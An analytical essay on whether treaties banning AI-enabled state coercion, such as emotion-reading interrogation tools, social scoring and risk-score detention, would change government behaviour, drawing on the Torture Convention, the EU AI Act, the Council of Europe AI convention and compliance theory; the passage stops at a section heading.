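# Will international prohibitions on AI-enabled coercion change what states actually do?

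## What is AI-enabled coercion, and what would count as a treaty changing state conduct?

AI-enabled coercion is the use of AI systems by a state, or with its consent, to force people to act, speak, confess or submit by threat, suffering or deprivation. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment (the Torture Convention) prohibits the gravest kind of coercion. More than 170 states have joined it, and some of them still torture people. Newer proposals would restrict the software itself. According to the United Nations' *Human rights in the administration of justice* (2024), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights wants states to ban AI applications that they cannot operate in full compliance with human rights law. Research on the Torture Convention is probably the closest evidence we have on whether such a ban would change what happens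 in police stations.

A man in police custody might answer questions in front of a camera while software reads his face, voice and pulse, scores the credibility of each answer, and plots his stress on a screen that only the interrogators see. Without hitting him, they can use the screen to find out which subject frightens him and when he is least able to hold out, and press him on that subject then. *Coercion without contact* (Pau Pérez-Sales, 2026) describes every part of this scene, along with software that recommends when to question a detainee, in what order and under what conditions. Pérez-Sales, who edits the *Torture Journal*, worries that medical-style monitoring becomes a means of control.

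Using the camera on the man is coercion only if refusal brings him some harm, such as pain, another night without sleep, a threat against his brother or a longer stay in the cell. A volunteer wearing the same sensors in a university laboratory can take them off and leave. Pérez-Sales argues that a detainee never has that freedom and so cannot really consent, even where the police say the software is only for assessment.

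The definition excludes pressure by one state on another, such as sanctions, and threats that an AI system might make on its own, without government involvement.

### The forms it takes

Pérez-Sales sorts technological coercion into three domains, which overlap in practice.

Interventions directed at the mind can monitor, infer or alter what a person thinks and feels. Beyond the stress monitor, the clearest example is a test based on the P300, a brainwave that appears when someone recognises something. An interrogator could show a detainee photographs of a flat where a banned group met, and electrodes on the scalp would pick up recognition even if the detainee denied it.

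Social control covers identifying people, tracking them, assigning them risk scores and cutting off their access to services. For example, police could run face recognition on footage of a protest, match the faces to an identity register, and block the marchers' bank accounts and travel passes, all without meeting any of them. This coerces the marchers by depriving them of services, and it coerces everyone else because they know it could happen to them.

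Social influence works on what people believe, fear and are willing to do. A security service might clone a journalist's voice, send a fabricated recording to her employer, and threaten to send more unless she drops a story. Pérez-Sales also includes propaganda and covert persuasion in this category, which makes it broader than coercion as defined above. Large amounts of false news that threatens nobody and takes nothing away may do great damage to a country's politics, but it persuades or confuses people rather than forcing them.

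### What is in use, and what is only proposed

Social control is the most developed form of AI-enabled coercion. The United Nations describes states building AI into policing, criminal justice and border management. Some police forces use predictive tools to estimate who might commit a crime and where, and those estimates can lead to searches, questioning and arrests. States also use face recognition at public gatherings, often without checking that the surveillance is proportionate.

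The evidence on interrogation is patchier. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, identified ten companies offering emotion recognition for public security, most of which suggested using it in interrogations. One firm, CM Cross, built a platform with a "Tension Index Table" whose readings range from "normal" to "additional inspection suggested". Another, Xinktech, reportedly sold its system to police and prosecutors in seven provinces and cities, including Xinjiang and Beijing. Much of this evidence comes from company marketing and local news, and a sale does not show whether or how officers used the product.

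Companies have continued to sell such systems. Zhang's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* reports that, at a more recent police-equipment fair in Beijing, the firm Tiandy showed a camera that reads the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once in about ten seconds. Tiandy claimed an accuracy above 90 per cent and recommended the camera for the waiting area outside interrogation rooms. It also said the system could flag officers who break protocol, for instance by questioning a suspect alone. The same system could therefore help to protect detainees or to coerce them, depending on who reads the output.

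Other systems have reached trials. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC, on condition of anonymity, about installing emotion-detection cameras in police stations in Xinjiang. According to The New Arab's report on the interview, *Chinese authorities testing 'emotion-recognition' technology on Muslim Uighurs*, officers held detainees in metal restraints while the system tracked small changes in their faces and produced a pie chart with a segment for anxiety. If the account is right, it is closer to the opening scene than anything else described here, but it comes from a single unnamed witness. In *INTU-AI*, Garcia, Grilo and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built for Portugal's military criminal police. It displays a suspect's apparent emotions, based on face and voice, on live graphs during the interview. They tested it only in training sessions and evaluated it with a questionnaire,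 in which about 65 per cent of respondents agreed that the emotion readings were accurate and the rest neither agreed nor disagreed. The design is not coercive in itself, and they present the tool as a way to support decisions and reduce paperwork.

Brain-based lie detection is still mostly at the research stage, and the United Nations lists it among the applications that scientists are still studying. Pérez-Sales notes that lawyers have tried to bring P300 tests and brain scans into criminal courts, but neither method has won general scientific or legal acceptance. Pérez-Sales names no product that plans an interrogation to maximise pressure, and no police force that uses one. That part of the opening scene is best read as a warning about what existing tools could do with little further development.

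Even a rich state can be unsure what it is buying. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* that the budget request was for a system aimed at employees and insider threats, not at detainees. Days later, the agency in charge of vetting told Sternstein (2026), for *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, that its polygraph research does not analyze voices, micro-expressions or coded facial movements. The agency did not address other models, described in its own slides, that search speech and text for signs of deception.

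### Whether the machines can tell

There is no sound basis for claiming that any of these products can detect lies in the conditions where police would use it. According to Pérez-Sales, a 2016 review by the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group concluded that no available technology could reliably distinguish truthful from deceptive answers in realistic operational conditions.

That finding is ten years old, and laboratory scores have risen since. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 system that reached 85 per cent accuracy on standard datasets, against roughly 54 per cent for unaided people. They also cite a review in which more than 70 per cent of the studies relied on simulated scenarios. A student paid to lie about a mock theft in such a study has little to fear, but a frightened detainee may show signs of stress while telling the truth. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025),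 which tested large language models on lie detection, describes existing detectors as weak at generalising across individuals, cultures and settings. According to the United Nations, face and emotion recognition also proved unreliable for checking the credibility of testimony in China's pilot programmes for AI judges.

Even a modest error rate can lead the software to flag many honest people. Suppose the 85 per cent accuracy held in a police station, for both liars and truth-tellers, and 20 of every 100 people questioned were lying. The software would flag 17 of the liars and 12 of the 80 people telling the truth, so about two in five of those flagged would be honest. At 70 per cent accuracy, well over half would be honest.

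However, a ban justified only by the technology's inaccuracy would miss much of the problem. The stress monitor in the opening case is useful to interrogators if it shows when the man is weakening, which may be easier than showing whether he is lying. Even a worthless score can contribute to coercion if he believes it, or if his interrogators do and keep pressing an innocent man to confess.

### Torture and ill-treatment

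Article 1 of the Torture Convention defines torture by elements that must all be present:

- Someone suffers severe pain or suffering, which may be physical or mental. The text requires no injury and no physical contact.
- Someone inflicts it intentionally. Suffering that results from an accident or from mere neglect does not qualify.
- The suffering serves a purpose. The article names obtaining information or a confession, punishing, and intimidating or coercing the victim or a third person, and adds any reason based on discrimination. The words "such purposes as" leave the list open to similar aims.
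- A public official, or another person acting in an official capacity, inflicts the suffering, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it. A private contractor's conduct can therefore count if officials know of it and let it happen.

The article then makes an exception for pain that arises only from lawful sanctions, such as the ordinary hardship of a prison sentence.

Article 16 covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that does not amount to torture, called ill-treatment from here on. Ill-treatment still requires official involvement, but it does not fully meet another element of torture. For example, the suffering may not be severe enough, or nobody may have inflicted it for a purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether severity or purpose matters more. The European Court of Human Rights emphasized severity in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), a case under Europe's own human rights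 treaty. British forces had hooded detainees, stood them against walls for hours, subjected them to continuous noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. The court found that this was inhuman and degrading treatment but not torture. Other lawyers hold that purpose and the victim's powerlessness distinguish torture from ill-treatment better than the severity of pain does.

How a method is classified affects states' legal duties. The Torture Convention obliges states to prevent both torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but it explicitly requires them to criminalise only torture, and explicitly bars only statements obtained through torture from use as evidence. Methods that leave no mark and build up slowly often fall near the boundary between the two categories, so Pérez-Sales wants severity judged cumulatively and in context, and concedes that no fixed threshold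 divides them.

### How a state comes under a treaty

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and they agree in stages. When a government signs, it declares that it intends to join. It must then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it is not yet bound by the duties in the text. India signed the Torture Convention in 1997 and had still not ratified it 25 years later.

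A state that has signed a treaty becomes bound by it through ratification. The government usually first obtains the consent its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a formal document. For the Torture Convention, it deposits this document with the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can become bound in one step, called accession. Studies of treaties generally treat ratification and accession alike.

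Even then, the treaty must enter into force, or take legal effect, under the conditions set out in its text. The Torture Convention needed twenty ratifications and entered into force in June 1987, two and a half years after the General Assembly adopted it. A state that joins later is bound from thirty days after it deposits its ratification or accession document.

States can also join a treaty on narrower terms by entering a reservation, a statement that excludes or limits an obligation. International law permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its object and purpose. When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994, it accepted the duty to prevent ill-treatment only to the extent that its constitution already prohibited such treatment. China ratified in 1988 but refused to let the treaty's expert committee open inquiries into reports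 of systematic torture on its territory. Both countries are listed as parties, though neither accepted everything in the treaty.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance means conduct that matches what a treaty requires, whatever the reason. The treaty effect is the difference between what a state does under the treaty and what it would have done without it. A state can easily comply without any treaty effect, if it would have acted the same way anyway, or change its conduct because of the treaty and still fall short of compliance.

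A state whose police have never tortured anyone, and never intended to, could ratify the Torture Convention and comply perfectly without the treaty changing its conduct. Another state's police might torture 1,000 people a year without the treaty. If, after ratification, some judges began to throw out forced confessions and some commanders grew nervous, the number might fall to 500. A list of compliant states would leave this state out because it still violates the treaty 500 times a year, even though the treaty spares another 500 people a year from torture.

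Most of the difficulty in the research arises because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. If the second state had also changed its government in the year it ratified, and its torture would have fallen to 600 victims anyway, then the treaty accounts for only 100 of the 500 fewer victims. A before-and-after comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. In a country sliding into civil war, torture may rise from 1,000 cases to 1,200 after ratification when it would otherwise have reached 1,500. The comparison would make the treaty look like a failure, although it prevented 300 cases.

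The treaty effect of a prohibition on AI-enabled coercion is the difference between what states do under it and what they would have done without it. A high compliance rate would not show that a ban had changed conduct, since every member could comply with a ban joined only by states that would not have used such coercion anyway. Continued violations would not show that a ban was useless, either.

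Measuring the effect of a ban on AI-enabled coercion also requires counting coercion by other means. If interrogators switch off an AI stress monitor and go back to keeping suspects awake for four nights, their state complies better with the ban, but the people it questions may be worse off.

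## Which forms of AI-enabled coercion are already forbidden, and what new rules are under negotiation?

The Torture Convention does not specify any technology, so an interrogator who uses software to cause severe suffering violates it if every element of Article 1 is present. In cases of AI-enabled coercion, at least one of these elements is often in doubt.

A 2020 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council by Nils Melzer, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, is the fullest official attempt to apply those elements to suffering without physical pain. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the council appoints to investigate and advise. Courts and governments cite their reports, but no state has to accept them, so Melzer's interpretation of the Convention is an argument, not settled law.

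Melzer reads the elements broadly. Suffering can be severe without resembling the pain of a serious injury, and its severity depends on the victim's age and health, how long the treatment lasts and what else is happening to them. The threat of a night in the cells might cause a child severe suffering but have no effect on a hardened offender. Officials act intentionally if severe suffering was a foreseeable result of something they did deliberately, whether or not they wanted it. Melzer excludes mere negligence, yet his summary also covers officials who "should have known" what would happen, which is usually a test of negligence. That ambiguity matters for officials who rely on a machine. He also requires the victim to be powerless, meaning unable to resist or escape. Article 1 does not mention this condition, but earlier rapporteurs had read it into the definition.

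### Interrogation guided by a stress monitor

In the case of the man in custody whose stress appears on the interrogators' screen, attribution and purpose are easy to establish, because police officers are public officials and they want a confession. The software also makes intent easier to prove. An interrogator who kept questioning an exhausted man could once claim not to have noticed his distress. That claim is hard to believe when a graph of the man's stress was on the screen, and if the system stores the graph, a court could examine it.

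Severity is harder to establish. The law would probably treat an hour of questions timed to his worst moments as merely unpleasant. Five nights of it, with the software choosing when to wake him and the officers threatening his brother, could well be torture, because Melzer considers the combined effects. He cites the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that torture can consist of acts "which, taken individually and out of context, may seem harmless". A judge would still struggle to determine how much suffering the monitor had added to that caused by the lost sleep and the threats. If the combined suffering fell short of torture, Melzer would almost always call the deliberate infliction of mental harm ill-treatment.

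Some uses of AI in interrogation might cause hardly any suffering. The electrodes that pick up a P300 recognition signal, for example, do not hurt. Pérez-Sales argues that painless brain-reading could still count as torture or ill-treatment if we understand torture as breaking a person's will. That is hard to reconcile with Article 1, which requires severe pain or suffering. Melzer takes a narrower position than Pérez-Sales. He would count mental harm that the victim does not feel, such as when drugs suppress the suffering while the treatment wrecks the victim's personality. A recognition test does not necessarily cause that kind of harm.

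The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties, provides a better basis for objecting to the test. Article 14 bars states from compelling an accused person to testify against himself or confess guilt. Lawyers can dispute whether a brainwave is testimony, but an objection under Article 14 doesn't require proof that the test caused pain.

Article 11 of the Torture Convention also requires states to keep their interrogation methods and practices under systematic review in order to prevent torture, and Article 16 extends this duty to ill-treatment. A state that let its police install stress monitors without any such review would arguably be in breach from the first day, even if no one had yet suffered.

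### Blackmail with material taken by spyware

A security service puts spyware on a lawyer's phone and copies intimate photographs. Someone using an anonymous account then threatens to show the photographs to her parents unless she drops a client.

Melzer proposed the term "cybertorture" for cases like this one. He complained that human rights bodies had treated abuse of the internet mainly as a threat to free expression, and had hardly considered that a state could torture someone through it. He wrote that digital technology can assist ordinary torture, for example by supplying interrogators with surveillance material or remotely triggering an electric stun belt. It can also, he added, cause severe mental suffering by itself, through threats, constant surveillance, public shaming or the manipulation of someone's data.

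He supports the latter claim by arguing that courts and UN committees already accept that fear alone can amount to torture. He also argues that a person whom a state systematically targets online cannot effectively defend herself or escape, and in that respect is like someone in custody. Not knowing who is behind the threats may make them worse, much as being hooded does for a prisoner. Studies of cyberbullying have found high levels of anxiety and depression, and a greater risk of suicide, among victims of harassment on a much smaller scale than a government could organise.

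The last step in Melzer's argument is the weakest. One of the reviews he cites covers children and young people, so it is weak evidence of what a lawyer of forty would suffer. Melzer is careful to write only that such campaigns "may well" cause suffering that is severe enough. The comparison with custody is also open to challenge, because the lawyer can change her phone, leave the country or defy the threat, though each of these might have serious consequences for her. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, defines torture as a crime against humanity only where the victim is in the custody or under the control of the accused. The Torture Convention contains no such wording, which would help her.

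The intent and purpose of the message are clear, but proving who sent it is difficult. Melzer's report does not address attribution, which earlier UN reports had covered. Pérez-Sales expects attribution to be the hardest question in many such cases, since a ministry, a spyware vendor, a data broker and a platform may all have been involved. Hiring a contractor would not protect the security service, but the lawyer still has to show that officials knew, and her only evidence may be the name of a deleted account.

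### Automatic exclusion from services

A provincial government gives every adult in a religious minority a compliance score. The software lowers the score of anyone who keeps a child out of the state boarding school. If the score falls below a certain level, the software blocks the family's bank cards, travel passes and clinic appointments until the child enrols.

The purpose is to coerce the parents, and it is also discriminatory. Melzer does not accept a benevolent aim as an excuse, and he gives the forced "re-education" of dissidents as an example. By his standard, officials could not justify the blocking by saying that it helps the children. Attribution is not a great problem either, because even if a private bank did the blocking, it would be acting on the ministry's instructions.

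Intent is harder to establish, because no official decided to hurt any particular family. Someone wrote the rule, someone else set the threshold, and a computer applied both. Melzer argues that where many people's acts combine to cause severe suffering, everyone who knowingly and purposefully contributes has the necessary intent. That would include an official who designed the rule knowing that families would go without medicine, but probably not a programmer who thought she was building a fraud filter.

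The main doubt is whether the suffering is severe enough to count as torture. A family that cannot take the train for a month has a serious grievance, but not a claim of torture. The claim is much stronger if the block stops them from buying insulin for a diabetic son. Most families would fall somewhere between. Article 1 also refers to suffering inflicted on "a person", so moderate hardship spread over ten thousand families does not add up to one case of torture. Pérez-Sales thinks that this kind of collective harm could amount to ill-treatment even where nobody can isolate one person's suffering, but accepts that the law would have to develop before it covered such cases.

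The government would also invoke the exception for lawful sanctions in its defence, because its own regulations provide for the blocks. Melzer replies that "lawful" refers to international law as well as domestic law, and that penalties with no end date or imposed on a whole group do not qualify. He must be right that compliance with domestic law is not enough, since otherwise any state could legalise torture by decree.

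### Detention on a risk score

If the police lock up a young man because a program rates him as likely to take part in unrest, his detention makes it clear that officials are responsible and that he is powerless.

One night in the cell would not be severe suffering for most adults. But Melzer observes that arbitrary detention generally becomes harder to bear the longer it lasts and the less the detainee can do about it. A man accused of throwing a stone can call a witness who saw him elsewhere, but a man detained on a risk score can do especially little, because no witness can show that he would not have rioted next month.

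Much then depends on why the police are holding him. If they want to make him inform on his friends or to scare his neighbours off the streets, Melzer calls this coercive detention and thinks it may amount to psychological torture. The same goes for detention on discriminatory grounds, such as a score that rises with membership of an ethnic group. But if the officers believe the score and only want to prevent a crime, their purpose is not one that Article 1 lists, and it does not clearly resemble any of those. Melzer finds it difficult to imagine anyone purposefully inflicting severe mental suffering on a powerless person without meeting the definition, but the officers would answer that they were not using his suffering for any purpose.

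His detention could still be unlawful. Article 9 of the Covenant prohibits arbitrary detention, regardless of how much the detainee suffers or what the police hoped to achieve. But the Covenant allows a state to suspend Article 9 in a public emergency, to the extent that the emergency strictly requires. Under the Torture Convention, no emergency can justify torture. States therefore have more room to argue about coercion that falls short of torture, even where some other rule forbids it.

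### When the interrogator is a machine

In all four cases, people make the rules, send the threats or hold the keys. In *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, McAllister (2017), then a law student, asked what would happen if a machine conducted the whole interrogation. She had in mind autonomous robots, which did not yet exist. Software can now hold a long conversation without supervision, so a machine interrogator no longer needs a robot's body.

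If such a machine tortured someone, prosecutors would look for a person who had intended the suffering. The machine may have no mind and so no intent, and its operator might never have ordered torture. The designers could say that nobody can predict everything a program of several million lines will do, especially when no single programmer knows all of it. McAllister also worried that courts might come to accept that machines have intentions, so that officials could blame a "rogue" machine and go free.

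In 2002 the US Justice Department narrowly interpreted the word "intent" in the definition of torture. It advised the White House that an interrogator lacked the specific intent for torture unless causing pain was his precise objective. By that logic, someone who hurt a detainee to get information was not torturing him.

She found existing doctrines inadequate. Under the Rome Statute, commanders are responsible for crimes they should have known their forces were committing, but this works badly if the machine's behaviour is unpredictable. She thought suing the manufacturer was a poor response to torture because it would at best produce a payment from the company's insurer.

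McAllister therefore proposed an additional protocol to the Torture Convention, a separate treaty that parties could join. It would judge an interrogation by what happened to the detainee, regardless of intent. It would declare that putting a robot in an interrogation room may foreseeably lead to abuse, and would hold the people behind the robot liable. She borrowed the idea of foreseeability from war crimes cases, in which mass displacement or forced conscription can help show that sexual violence was foreseeable. The protocol would also cover using a machine as a threat, since a detainee left alone with one might believe that only a human could show him mercy. The law on threats is unsettled. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a threat of torture can itself be torture, but found that the police threats in that case were inhuman treatment rather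 than torture. The parties would have to renew the protocol periodically, and rewrite it if the technology had changed too much.

The case for a protocol looks weaker if Melzer's later reading of intent is correct. Article 1 concerns the intent of officials, not machines, and on Melzer's view an official who leaves a detainee with a machine that will foreseeably torment him has the necessary intent. That reading would achieve much of what McAllister wanted without a new treaty. It would not cover officials who honestly failed to foresee what the machine would do, so the "should have known" ambiguity matters in those cases. McAllister's own solution, a test based on conduct alone, would also need another way to distinguish torture from an accident or a badly run prison, because intent is part of what separates them.

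McAllister anticipated the objection that the Convention was already good enough. She replied that it had not stopped the CIA's torture programme, which used human interrogators, so nobody should expect it to restrain machines. But that failure may have had more to do with the US government's willingness to obey than with the Convention's wording, and lawyers who could twist the Convention could presumably twist a protocol too. She was more persuasive on the complaint that a protocol would mainly concern the few countries with advanced robots. Countries without them also have a stake, because another country's robots might question their citizens and soldiers. She recalled that Russia had sought limits on new weapons at the Hague in 1899 because it feared Western industry.

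Scholars disagree about how much new law AI requires. In Pérez-Sales's survey of the debate, some, such as Ligthart, think existing rights are enough once courts spell out how they apply. Others want new mental rights that would bar anyone from forcing people to reveal their thoughts or punishing them for thinking. Teo saw a deeper mismatch in 2022, because human rights law is built around distinct events with an identifiable cause, whereas the harms of AI build up gradually across many systems. Ligthart's view fits the stress monitor fairly well, but Teo's seems closer to the truth for the families with blocked bank cards.

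### The AI Framework Convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe opened the AI Framework Convention for signature. The convention, which covers AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council has 46 member states, runs the European Court of Human Rights and is separate from the European Union.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence bans no specific use of AI. Parties must ensure that what they do with AI systems, from design to retirement, is consistent with their existing human rights obligations and respects general principles such as human dignity, individual autonomy, transparency, privacy and non-discrimination. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and act on what they find. Under Article 16, each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the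 decision is its own. A government that saw nothing wrong with AI-calibrated interrogation would therefore face no specific ban on it under the convention.

Its provisions on remedies might be more useful in practice to someone like the young man with the risk score. Parties must document systems that can significantly affect human rights and give authorised bodies access to that information. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people enough information to challenge the decision. Affected people must also have a real chance to complain to a competent authority. The Torture Convention gives victims a right to complain and to obtain redress, but it has no provision on explaining how an algorithm reached its result.

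Under the treaty, a private company that runs an AI system for the police is subject to the same rules as the police. For other private activity, such as developing and selling a stress monitor, each party to the treaty can either apply its main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway has chosen to apply the obligations. The EU will do the same through its own AI legislation, while Ukraine has opted for other measures.

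The treaty's largest gap concerns security. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. The national security exemption is given on the understanding that these activities still comply with international law, including human rights law, so a secret service that tortures with the help of AI remains bound by the Torture Convention. But the exemption frees it from the new duties to assess risk, keep documentation and provide a way to complain, which would help a victim find out what had happened.

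The treaty does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force about three months later. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. The signatories include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China or Russia.

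### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans outright several practices that states could use to coerce people. These bans, set out in Article 5, have applied directly in all 27 member states since February 2025.

| Prohibited practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so as to distort their behaviour | Only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
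| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation | Same condition of significant harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics over time | Only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting that a particular person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits; predictions about places generally fall outside the ban |
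| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Inferring sensitive traits, such as religion or political opinions, from biometric data | Police may label or filter biometric data that they acquired lawfully |
| Real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Legal, normally with prior authorisation, to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes |

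The Act would help the families with blocked bank cards more than the Torture Convention does. Losing access to a clinic because of a choice of school looks very much like unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, and the families would not have to prove severe suffering. The young man would have a good case if the program had relied only on his profile, but a weaker one if it had supported officers who were already working from verifiable facts linking him to a crime.

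Article 5 bans employers and schools from reading the emotions of employees and pupils from their faces, but the ban does not extend to police stations, so it does not cover the stress monitor. According to the European Commission guidelines that Pérez-Sales cites, emotion recognition elsewhere is "high-risk", which means it is allowed but brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. A defence lawyer could argue that the police had exploited a detainee's vulnerability, but the clause on vulnerability concerns age, disability and social or economic situation, and being under arrest is not obviously any of these. Article 5 hardly applies to the lawyer with spyware on her phone, because neither the theft nor the threat needs to involve an AI system.

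A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million, and each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities. The vendor of a prohibited system may therefore face a larger fine than the police force that bought it.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. If the police then use the same system on ordinary suspects, the Act applies to that use. A government that wanted to keep a system outside the Act would therefore have a strong reason to let only its intelligence service use it.

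### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The longest attempt to prohibit a use of AI by treaty concerns weapons rather than coercion. For more than ten years, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

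States met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. It also reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count may overstate firm support because it includes states that were only open to negotiating, but support was still broad.

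As the conference opened, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already covered such weapons, and it objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

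*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened. By Thursday evening, it included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

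The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is complete. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

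Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions. Stanciuc cites a Brazilian diplomat who said the supporters were afraid of leaving with nothing. Under a consensus rule, a state that does not want a prohibition can wait while those that want one weaken it to keep the reluctant state in the talks. The experts' next text will also need consensus, so Russia and the United States have given up very little.

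States that want a ban can also negotiate one outside this forum. When the forum failed to ban landmines, and later cluster munitions, willing governments wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Both treaties ban the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either.

A ban on AI-enabled coercion would not necessarily go through a forum that requires consensus. The UN General Assembly can adopt a human rights treaty by majority vote, as it did in 2002 with the Optional Protocol to the Torture Convention, which provides for visits to places of detention. The vote was 127 to 4, with 42 abstentions. The United States voted against the protocol and has never joined it. A powerful state may thus be unable to prevent such a treaty from being adopted, but it can still decline to be bound. The governments that resisted rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva also may not resist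 a ban on coercion as hard, because an AI stress monitor in a police station doesn't offer them the military advantage over each other that autonomous weapons do.

As of early December 2026, no treaty is dedicated to AI-enabled coercion, and governments have not begun to negotiate one. McAllister's protocol is still a proposal in a law review, and the proposed treaty on trade in torture equipment would cover the sale of tools but not everything states do with them.

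## Why would a treaty change what a government does to its own people?

A government gains no advantage over other governments by using an AI stress monitor, so they would have little reason to complain if it broke a ban on using one.

Many treaties hold because of reciprocity. If Japan breaks a trade agreement by taxing Australian beef, Australia can tax Japanese cars. Both governments expect to go on trading for decades, so the threat of retaliation usually keeps them to the agreement. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, calls such agreements self-enforcing because each party gains more by keeping them than by breaking them.

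Reciprocity gives states some reason to comply with a treaty in war, when each side holds the other's prisoners, but almost no reason to comply when the victims are their own people. No government responds to torture in a neighbour's police stations by torturing its own citizens, and doing so would put little pressure on the neighbour. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) describes the harm from this kind of retaliation as "low to nonexistent". Governments can punish each other in other ways, but they seldom do so over human rights. Hathaway cites a count of 119 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990, with human rights a significant motive in fewer than 25.

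### A simple decision rule

Suppose a government coerces a detainee whenever the benefit it expects is greater than the penalty it expects. It then coerces when

B > d × s × C

Here B is the benefit, such as a confession or a frightened opposition, and d is the chance that someone detects the coercion. s is the chance that a penalty follows detection, and C is the harm that penalty would do to the government. The idea is old, and Hathaway notes that the international lawyer Louis Henkin called a version of it "the cynic's formula".

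The following numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Let B be 10, C be 100 and d be 0.5. If s is 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is less than 10, so the government coerces even though the full penalty is ten times the benefit. If a treaty raises s to 0.3, the expected penalty rises to 15 and the government stops, because the same penalty is now more likely.

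In this example, the government's choice changes at an s of 0.2. A treaty that raised s from 0.1 to 0.19 would make a penalty almost twice as likely without changing what the government does.

A ministry deals with many detainees, and some matter to it more than others. When s is 0.1, it coerces anyone worth more than 5 to it. If the treaty raises s to 0.3, that threshold rises to 15, so the treaty protects detainees worth between 5 and 15. It might save a suspected burglar from a beating but do nothing for a suspected bomber whose confession is worth 40.

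Scholars of compliance disagree about which of these terms a treaty can change, and some deny that governments usually calculate this way.

### The sceptics

Sceptics think that a human rights treaty doesn't change a government's incentives. Simmons quotes two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who wrote in 2005 that "most human rights practices are explained by coercion or coincidence of interest." By coercion they meant pressure from stronger states. On their view, a government that stopped torturing probably did so because a powerful ally insisted or because torture no longer served its interests, and would have stopped without the treaty. Yonatan Lupu's statistical work gives them some support. According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage, he found in 2013 that treaties on torture and civil rights had no apparent effect once he accounted for which states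 choose to join.

Simmons argues that if human rights treaties had no effect, every government would have ratified all of them quickly, and that has not happened. The United States, the most powerful state, has been among the more reluctant. By Hathaway's count, it had ratified only 7 of 19 universal human rights treaties by 1999, compared with a median of 10 for the other 165 countries in her data. Such reluctance suggests that governments fear a treaty might constrain them, but it does not show that treaties actually do.

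It is also hard to say what would prove the sceptics wrong. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that no calculation can settle whether a state kept its promises only because it was in its interest. Nor can one settle whether states generally keep their word, and they treat both claims as assumptions that a researcher has to choose between.

### Management and capacity

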